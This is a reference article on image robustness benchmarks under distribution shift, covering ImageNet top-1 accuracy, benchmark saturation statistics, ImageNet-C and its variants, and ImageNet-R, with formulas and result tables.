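# Image robustness benchmarks under distribution shift, and what to do when top-1 accuracy no longer separates models

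## What these benchmarks measure, and when one counts as saturated

An image robustness benchmark is a set of labelled pictures that tests whether a recognition model can still name objects in pictures unlike those it learned from. The pictures may be photographs with added blur or noise, paintings and cartoons of familiar objects, photographs that an earlier model got wrong, or generated images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of why such tests matter in practice: a self-driving car in a sandstorm, dirt collecting on a factory camera, and a hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the training images.

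Most of the well-known benchmarks take their classes from ImageNet and mainly report the share of images a model classifies correctly or incorrectly. A benchmark helps to compare models only while better models get visibly better scores, and on several of these benchmarks the scores no longer separate the best models. The usual response is to build a harder benchmark, but it can lower every model's score by the same number of points and leave the gaps between models unchanged.

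### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. The name usually means the subset used in an annual competition from 2010 onwards. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became standard, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept private. The photographs came from Flickr and search engines. Paid online workers voted on whether each image showed a given class, and each image has exactly one label. Many classes are more specific than everyday speech requires, including 120 breeds of dog.

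Top-1 accuracy on the dataset is the share of images for which the model's best guess matches the label, and top-1 error is the remaining share. Top-5 error, the competition's main criterion, is the share of images whose correct class is not among the model's five best guesses. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines both error measures and uses the validation images as the test set for most of its experiments, which has since become standard practice.

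By 2017, the competition had little room left for improvement. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification track. Top-1 accuracy, a stricter measure, remained in use. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe it as still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. Of the ten models they scored against the original labels, the best, EVA-02, reached 91.3%, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that answers in words, reached 72.5%. Top-1 accuracy on the unaltered validation images is called clean accuracy, and it is the baseline from which robustness researchers measure losses.

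### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested on. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the categories are the same.

Statisticians call this case covariate shift. If X is an image and Y is its class, the joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), where P(X) describes how often each kind of image appears and P(Y|X) describes which class goes with a given image. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes between training and test while P(Y|X) stays the same. Schneider and colleagues apply this definition to photographs with added blur and noise, which change the pixels but not the correct class.

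The second condition keeps the correct answer the same when the pictures change. Without it, a drop in accuracy would mix failures to recognise the object with disagreements about what to call it. Real test sets meet this condition only approximately. Volkov and colleagues' annotators had to decide whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and the team eventually gave toys, drawings and other stylised depictions a separate marker. An image blurred so heavily that the object is hidden no longer has a correct answer.

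Whether a test set is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, also depends on the model. Cartoons are OOD for a network trained only on photographs, but may not be for one with web-scale training, which uses hundreds of millions or billions of loosely filtered internet images.

Many web-scale models are tested on ImageNet by zero-shot classification, without ever training on its labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training moves their outputs closer together for matching pairs and further apart for mismatched ones. To classify an image, the user inserts each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a {label}", encodes all 1,000 phrases, and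 picks the class whose phrase has the encoding closest to the image's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet with this method, about the same as the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled training images.

### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers have called benchmarks saturated because models matched human scores, came near 100%, or stopped improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation. Matching human performance implies neither, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

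A test on which scores have stagnated below the ceiling may separate models again once a new kind of model scores well above the rest. That can't happen when scores are already at the ceiling.

To put a number on the first condition, Akhtar and colleagues take the scores of the top k models on a leaderboard, from s₁ (the best) down to s_k, with k = 5 by default. For a test set of n items they compute four quantities:

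- the standard error of one score, SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^α
- the standard error of the gap between first and k-th, SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s_k)² )
- the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s_k) / SE_Δ
- the saturation index, exp(−R²)

The standard error estimates how much a score would vary across fresh sets of test items of the same kind. R expresses the first model's lead over the k-th in units of standard error. When the lead is much smaller than the standard error, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. As the lead grows to several standard errors, the index approaches 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five levels: very low (under 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. The exponent α sets how much the formula reduces the size of the test set. With α = 1 every item counts, and with the default α = 0.5 a test of 10,000 items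 counts as 100.

The index does not account for a test's ceiling, the highest score a model could achieve. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed language test, has an index of 0.99 although its leading models get only about 79% right, so Akhtar and colleagues classify it as stagnating. Their method also uses the best observed score as the ceiling instead of estimating the ceiling independently, so the best model is always at the ceiling. Distinguishing saturation from stagnation therefore requires outside knowledge of the test, such as how many of its labels are right.

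A benchmark can be rated "low" in saturation even when its first and fifth models are statistically indistinguishable. By the usual 95% standard, two models differ when R exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02, but the "low" level covers values of R from about 1.1 to 2.1. Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, falls in this level with an R of 1.23 and an index of 0.22, yet the paper describes it as having strong discriminative power.

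### What predicted saturation in 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 benchmarks for language models. They gathered candidates from 61 reports by model developers and from highly cited papers, kept those with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, and added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties. The index was high or very high (0.7 or above) for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. They also set out to test six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate faster.

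| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public test data, against private | 56 and 4 | No meaningful difference |
| English only, against multilingual | 44 and 16 | Higher raw rate, but the English tests were 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or hybrid items, against human-authored | Several groups of differing age | Expert-curated tests less saturated at comparable ages; fully synthetic ones low too, but recent |
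| Closed answers such as multiple choice, against open ones | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | All 60 | Index rises with age; citations add nothing significant once age is accounted for |
| Templated items, against free-form | 14 and 46 | No significant difference |

In a joint regression on all the recorded properties, age and size stood out as predictors, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. On its own, age has a modest effect. The saturated share rises from 42.9% among tests under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, and the trend is not statistically significant. The size effect comes partly from how the index is calculated. The standard error shrinks as a test grows, so a larger test gets a lower index from the same gap between models. The comparison of public and private data includes only four private benchmarks,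 too few to show that keeping test data private does not help.

The study excluded every benchmark that uses images. Its formula still applies to image benchmarks, because it was made for averages such as top-1 accuracy, but its findings about age, size and curation are at most suggestive for them.

### How the verdict depends on counting the test set

The following example, calculated for this reference and not taken from a published result, shows how much α matters. Suppose the first and fifth models score 85.2% and 84.5% on a test of 7,500 images.

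| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 (default) |
|---|---|---|
| Images counted (n_eff) | 7,500 | about 87 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.59 points | 5.4 points |
| R | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Saturation index | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Level | low | very high |

The same two scores can indicate a barely or thoroughly saturated benchmark, depending on α. The 0.7-point lead doesn't reach the 95% standard in either column, but a lead of about 1.2 points would be enough with α = 1, while α = 0.5 would require more than 10 points.

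Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and a few very large ones would have dominated if they had used raw counts. That is a sensible reason when the aim is to rank unlike benchmarks against one another. The rankings at α = 0.5 and α = 1 are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stay at the same saturation level. Because a larger α can only lower the index, the count of 29 saturated benchmarks could fall at α = 1 but not rise. The paper's main example of saturation is MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Its index is 0.92, but drops to about 0.14 when recomputed with α = 1.

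For deciding whether two models differ on a given test, α = 1 is the better choice unless the items are related, since related items carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found a true standard error about three times the naive one. The square-root rule inflates the standard error of a 7,500-image test by a factor of more than nine, far more than the dependence between items did in DROP.

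The index also depends on which models are compared. Among the ten that Volkov and colleagues scored on ImageNet, the first and fifth are 4.8 points apart, which gives an index of about 0.07 even with α = 0.5. By that reckoning, ImageNet is not saturated at all. But the ten models come from several families, and the top five on a leaderboard would have closer scores.

### Comparing models image by image

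All of these formulas treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of images. Usually both models are tested on the same images, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each image and computing the standard error of those differences. This reduces the variance of the gap by twice the covariance of the two models' per-image scores, divided by n. The reduction is large when the models tend to get the same images right and the same images wrong, because those images add almost nothing to the noise.

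Image classifiers strongly tend to be right and wrong on the same images. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

In the example above, a lead of 0.7 points amounts to a net difference of about 52 images out of 7,500. If the two models differ in correctness on 15% of the images, as the average pair did in that study, the standard error of the gap falls from 0.59 to 0.45 points and R rises from 1.2 to about 1.6. If they differ on only 8%, which is plausible for two closely related models, R exceeds 2.1 and the lead becomes significant. The average accuracies are the same in both cases, so a leaderboard that publishes only averages leaves out this information, and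 adding an error bar to each model does not supply it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about language models, that in general no single error bar per model can replace the comparisons between pairs.

### Why a robustness score stops informing

Statistics can show that the top models perform alike on a test, but explaining why requires examining the images, labels and training data. The best explanation is a true ceiling, where the models can do the task and few errors remain. Akhtar and colleagues count that as progress, provided the test measured what it was meant to. Wrong labels can look like a true ceiling, because a model that identified every image correctly would still score below 100%. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels to be incorrect.

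A benchmark can also fail to separate models because nearly all of them score close to chance, which is called a floor effect. Schneider and colleagues note that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores at chance level on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs. A floor effect is a form of stagnation and can disappear when stronger models arrive.

Finally, the training data may already contain the shift, in which case the score reflects ordinary recognition more than robustness. Schneider and colleagues compared two versions of one network on corrupted photographs, using an error scale on which AlexNet scores 100. The version trained only on ImageNet scored 66.6, and the version first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images scored 51.7. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model on unlabelled test images, reduced the first version's error by about 10 points and the second's by almost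 nothing. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of training on blurred and compressed pictures from the benefit of training on far more pictures of every kind.

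## ImageNet-C: photographs with noise, blur, weather and compression added

ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet validation photographs with artificial corruptions added, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, and it became a popular test of whether a classifier tolerates poor image quality. Every corrupted image keeps the original photograph's label, even if that label is wrong.

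### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each kind of damage, or "corruption". They ran 15 of these programs at five severities on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which gives 75 damaged versions of each photograph and 3.75 million test images. They provide four more corruptions, one per family, for tuning.

| Family | Test corruptions | Held out for tuning |
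|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruptions imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. Where possible, the corruptions vary randomly, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

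The corruptions range in severity from barely visible to destructive. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of an image, uses ImageNet-C but omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Such images also lower the best achievable score.

A network trained on the benchmark's 15 corruptions could score well, but its score would be weak evidence of how it handles corruptions absent from its training. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on these corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They permit training with other distortions, as well as ordinary cropping and mirroring.

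### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Write E(f, s, c) for the top-1 error of model f on corruption c at severity s, and E(f, clean) for its error on the unaltered images. The benchmark has two scores for each corruption, both usually multiplied by 100:

- corruption error: CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)
- relative corruption error: Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

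The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors and compares how many mistakes two models make on corrupted images. The relative mCE averages the 15 relative corruption errors to compare how much accuracy the models lose when images are corrupted.

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changes in brightness. Using AlexNet is a convention, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE would equal the ordinary average error.

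For example, under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 88.6%, and ResNet-50's is about 70.9%, calculated from its published score. ResNet-50's corruption error is therefore 70.9 / 88.6 = 0.80, or 80. On clean images, AlexNet's error is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0 / 45.1 = 1.04, or 104. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy photographs, but adding noise increases its error slightly more.

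An mCE measures a model's error relative to AlexNet's, so it is not an error rate, although authors often print it with a percent sign. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reports a model with an mCE of 22.0% and a top-1 error of 17.1% on the same images. AlexNet's average error over the 15 corruptions is 78.9%, so multiplying an mCE by 0.79 gives a fair estimate of the top-1 error. A model that got every image wrong would have an mCE of about 129.

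Because of this division, the mCE gives more weight to progress on the corruptions that AlexNet handled best. Reducing a model's error by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness, but by only 1.1 for impulse noise.

### From AlexNet to ResNet, and past it

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored a series of networks that had learned only from clean ImageNet photographs.

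| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, but the relative mCE hardly changed. Corruptions lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that ResNet-50 did better on corrupted photographs mostly because it was more accurate in general.

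The relative mCE is a rough measure because its denominator is small for corruptions that barely affect AlexNet. JPEG compression lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only 17 points, and SqueezeNet, a compact network with similar clean accuracy, has a relative corruption error of 229 on it. Leaving out JPEG compression and elastic distortion lowers ResNet-50's relative mCE from 105 to about 100. The conclusion still holds, but a five-point difference in relative mCE means little.

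DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine features from more layers or parallel branches, did not follow the pattern. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so ImageNet-C reverses their ranking as well as lowering accuracy.

### How training on altered images lowered the score

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried repairing images with a standard noise filter before classifying them, but this raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the filter removed fine detail from images with corruptions other than noise. This side effect would not have shown up on a benchmark that contained only noise.

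Data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images, worked much better. In *AugMix* (2019), Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues describe a method that makes varied images without straying far from the original:

1. Draw three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the photograph and blend the three results with random weights.
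3. Blend the outcome with the original photograph, again with a random weight.
4. Make two such variants and penalise the network when its class probabilities differ between them and the original.

The penalty in the last step is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]. Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's class probabilities for the original and the two variants, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

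To keep the ImageNet-C test fair, AugMix's training augmentations exclude changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, as well as patch masking, noise and blur. AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%.

The starting point of 80.6 is about four mCE points higher than the 76.7 Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for ResNet-50, the same architecture with the same clean error. A gap of this size between two papers can therefore come from differences in training or evaluation unrelated to the method under test.

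DeepAugment, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), alters images less predictably. It passes each photograph through a network built to compress or enlarge images, and randomly disrupts that network while it runs, for example by zeroing or negating some of its weights. The output shows the same object with unusual distortions. The classifier then trains on the distorted and clean photographs together.

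Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowers ResNet-50's mCE to 53.6. Rusak and colleagues list an mCE of 44.5 for the same combination on a version of the larger ResNeXt-101. The same network scores 51.7 when first trained on billions of Instagram images, so on this benchmark, distorting the 1.28 million training photographs helped more than adding new ones.

The score fell much further with Noisy Student, the method in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019). A teacher network labels 300 million unlabelled images, and a student at least as large learns from them while random augmentation and other noise make its task harder. The student then becomes the next teacher. After three rounds, the EfficientNet-L2 network reached an mCE of 28.3.

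Much of the gap between Noisy Student and ResNet-50 comes from the network itself. EfficientNet-L2 has 480 million parameters, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50, and scores 42.5 without Noisy Student. Image size also matters. That score and the earlier Noisy Student score are for images 299 pixels wide. At the more common 224 pixels, Noisy Student scores 30.0.

The step from ResNet-50 to Noisy Student reduced the accuracy lost to corruptions, which the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50 had not changed. Noisy Student's top-1 error is 11.6% on clean images and 22.2% on ImageNet-C, a loss of about 11 points compared with ResNet-50's 37. Its mCE of 28.3 still left room for improvement, since it would have been about 15 if corruptions had not reduced the model's accuracy. All of these scores are for unadapted models, and test-time adaptation later reduced Noisy Student's mCE to 22.0.

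### When training images resemble the test

Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training may not keep the test independent. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested them on motion blur. None of the networks had trained on blur, but those trained on geometric changes such as shifts did much better than the baseline, while those trained on colour changes did not. This is probably because several shifted copies of a photograph, laid over one another, look like motion blur.

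To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues record how an alteration changes the last hidden layer of a classifier, averaged over a sample of images. This average, f(t), gives each alteration t a position in a feature space. They then draw a large set A of random augmentations from the training scheme and find the one nearest to the corruption's average position:

d = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

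They use the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they mixed impulse noise with motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost no training images contained that noise.

The team then trained networks with 512 different augmentation schemes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6, and it reached 0.90 for impulse noise. The correlation was weak for brightness, JPEG compression and pixelation. The resemblance between an augmentation and a corruption therefore predicts much, but not all, of the augmentation's benefit.

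### ImageNet-C-bar

If gains on ImageNet-C depend on how closely the training augmentations resemble its corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space, including checkerboard masks, sparkles and concentric waves. They called the new set ImageNet-C-bar, usually written with a line over the C. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would have nearly the same error on both sets, and they chose the ten corruptions before looking at the results of other training methods. The scores below are top-1 errors in percent, not mCEs, and the last two columns give the ordinary network's error minus each method's error.

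| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of operations) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet (textures taken from artworks) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (noise learned to mislead the network) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
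| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its advantage on unfamiliar corruptions. Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it, while the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept a little over half.

The new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar do not seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation, and found no consistent rise in error. One of them, ResNeSt, had an error of 44.4% on ImageNet-C and 41.6% on ImageNet-C-bar.

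The scores in the table span 9.4 points on ImageNet-C-bar and 17.1 on ImageNet-C, so by that measure ImageNet-C-bar separates the methods less well. But AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which are practically tied on ImageNet-C, are 4.2 points apart on ImageNet-C-bar, enough to matter when choosing between them. A second test can be useful without being harder or spreading the scores more widely, if it distinguishes methods that the first could not.

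Like ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar has only a small sample of corruptions, ten in all. Leaving out two of them, checkerboard and a type of speckled noise, brings Patch Gaussian to 57.2% and AutoAugment to 57.3%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions like any other data and reserving some dissimilar ones for the final test. ImageNet-C's four held-out corruptions are too similar to the 15 in the main set to be used this way.

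### Corruptions that follow the depth of the scene

ImageNet-C also treats photographs as flat. In a real photograph distant objects disappear into fog first, and a moving camera blurs nearby objects more than distant ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

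I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β · d(x))

R(x) is the clean image at pixel x, A is the light scattered by the atmosphere, d(x) is the distance to the object and β sets the thickness of the fog. ImageNet has no distance measurements, so the team estimated them with another network. In a separate check on indoor scenes, errors on images made with estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with errors on images made with true distances.

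The ImageNet version, ImageNet-3DCC, produced broadly the same trends as ImageNet-C, but adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped much less, and ANT no longer outperformed AugMix. Both results match those on ImageNet-C-bar, even though Kar and colleagues chose corruptions for their realism, while Mintun and colleagues looked for ones dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C. This agreement is the 3D version's main contribution to the comparison of classifiers.

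### What the suite measures and misses

ImageNet-C measures average tolerance of low-level damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy over a set of corruptions C:

E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Adversarial robustness is the minimum probability of a correct prediction over all changes δ smaller than a bound b, rather than the average over corruptions: min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ). A model can have a low mCE and still fail on a change designed to fool it.

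Some evidence suggests that artificial corruptions can stand in for real ones. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every type of intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. They tested only blur, and the evidence for snow, frost and sensor noise is thinner.

The benefit of augmentation did not extend to changes in what was photographed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to classify North American shopfronts and tested it on French ones. Its error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and with DeepAugment the error on French shopfronts was 59.1%. On photographs of clothing with unfamiliar viewpoints, sizes and amounts of occlusion, augmentation helped little more than it did on ordinary test images. *ImageNet-D* (2024) introduces a set of generated images and tests AugMix, DeepAugment and two similar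 methods on them. All four methods improved the mCE, but on the generated images they did no better than ordinary training, or worse. More generally, robustness to synthetic shifts transfers weakly to natural ones.

ImageNet-C contains no new poses, settings or artistic styles. It also applies one corruption at a time, apart from the light JPEG compression of every saved file, whereas a photograph taken from a moving car on a foggy night can have motion blur, fog and noise at once. The training data of web-scale models may already include images with the individual corruptions.

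### What researchers use it for in 2026

ImageNet-C remains in use for developing training methods on moderately sized networks, whose scores are far below the maximum. Two papers from August 2026, *Suppress and Diversify* and *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, test on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNetV2-C, which applies the 15 original corruptions to a newer collection of photographs. Using all four guards against favoring a method that happens to suit one set of corruptions. The second paper also trains its ResNet-50 without AugMix, so AugMix cannot account for the gains.

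Other researchers include the benchmark as one column in a comparison of architectures. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.5 for a network with 57 million parameters and 42.6 for a competing network with 99 million. The near tie is useful evidence that the smaller network is no less robust, but it doesn't show that either one is more robust. The 75 versions of a photograph are related. If they carried no more information than one version, the standard error of such a gap would be about 0.3 points of top-1 error, not counting the larger effects of training recipes.

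*SwordBench* uses ImageNet-C's Gaussian and shot noise to degrade images in a controlled way, and does not rank classifiers by mCE. Some robustness papers now leave ImageNet-C out. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), which aims to stop models from relying on misleading backgrounds and similar cues, lists five "standard" out-of-distribution benchmarks: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and SI-Score. These change the style, pose, background or position of objects, or collect photographs that earlier models got wrong. None is built around noise, blur or compression.

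## ImageNet-R: paintings, cartoons and other renditions

ImageNet-R is a test set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2020, in the same paper as DeepAugment. It covers a change missing from ImageNet-C, whose corrupted images are still photographs. For example, an embroidered lion has roughly the shape of a lion but the texture of thread.

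People recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet had little chance to learn to do this, because its annotators were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc."

### From Flickr searches to 30,000 images

The team searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "origami", "tattoo" and "video game". Paid online workers kept the results that showed the intended object, and graduate students then removed images with a wrong label or more than one possible label. The team also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, an earlier set of about 50,000 black-and-white sketches. They left out mirrored copies, all-black images and one class that ImageNet-Sketch's makers had collected incorrectly.

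ImageNet-R covers 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, partly because renditions of some objects, such as strawberries, are easier to find than renditions of others, such as radiators. Using fewer classes also reduced labelling mistakes, since annotators would struggle to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. Without such similar classes, a model's remaining mistakes are more serious. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary validation photographs from these 200 classes, compared with 23.9% for all 1,000, but it misclassifies 63.9% of the images in ImageNet-R.

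### Four hypotheses about robustness

Hendrycks and colleagues used the new images to test four proposed ways to make networks more robust: larger models, self-attention (components that let distant parts of an image influence one another), varied data augmentation, and pre-training on more data. Every row below except the last shows a version of ResNet-50. The photographs are validation images from the same 200 classes.

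| Network or training | Error on photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 | 65.8 |
| Self-attention | 7.0 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 94.0 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 68.3 |
| Style transfer (textures taken from artworks) | 8.9 | 58.5 | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 65.3 |
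| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-152 (a larger model) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 69.3 |

ImageNet-R separated these networks better than photographs did. Excluding adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, error rates span 2.1 points on photographs and 10.7 on ImageNet-R. The standard error of a single score is about 0.3 points on both sets, so the wider spread gives more information about how the networks differ.

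Larger models and varied augmentation lowered error on ImageNet-R. Self-attention made little difference, though it raised ResNet-152's error from 58.7% to 60.0%. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images, lowered error by only 1.1 points, much less than its 10.9-point reduction in mCE on ImageNet-C would suggest.

The drop in accuracy from photographs to renditions is a poor score by itself. Adversarial training has the smallest drop in the table, 43.5 points, but only because its accuracy on photographs is so low.

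Hendrycks and colleagues read the results as support for the texture bias hypothesis, the idea that ImageNet networks rely too heavily on texture. Augmentations that distort texture reduced the error, even when they did not resemble art. DeepAugment, which uses no artworks, did slightly better than style transfer, and a variant that distorts images with untrained, randomly generated networks reached an error of 57.6%. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) likewise describes ImageNet-R as emphasising shape over texture. The evidence is indirect, however, because renditions change more than texture. A cartoon dog may have enormous eyes, the wrong colours and no background, and any of these could cause an error.

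The results also contradicted an earlier claim that augmentation does not help with naturally occurring shifts. Augmentation clearly helped on ImageNet-R, although the same paper found almost no benefit for foreign shopfronts.

### What one score leaves out

ImageNet-R's usual score pools every kind of rendition, so two models could have the same score even if one fails on origami and the other on tattoos. Its 200 classes are things people often draw, so the score is weak evidence about radiators and other rarely depicted objects.

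Some ImageNet-R images are not clearly renditions. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues counted 859 renditions, 22 natural images and 119 ambiguous cases (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024).

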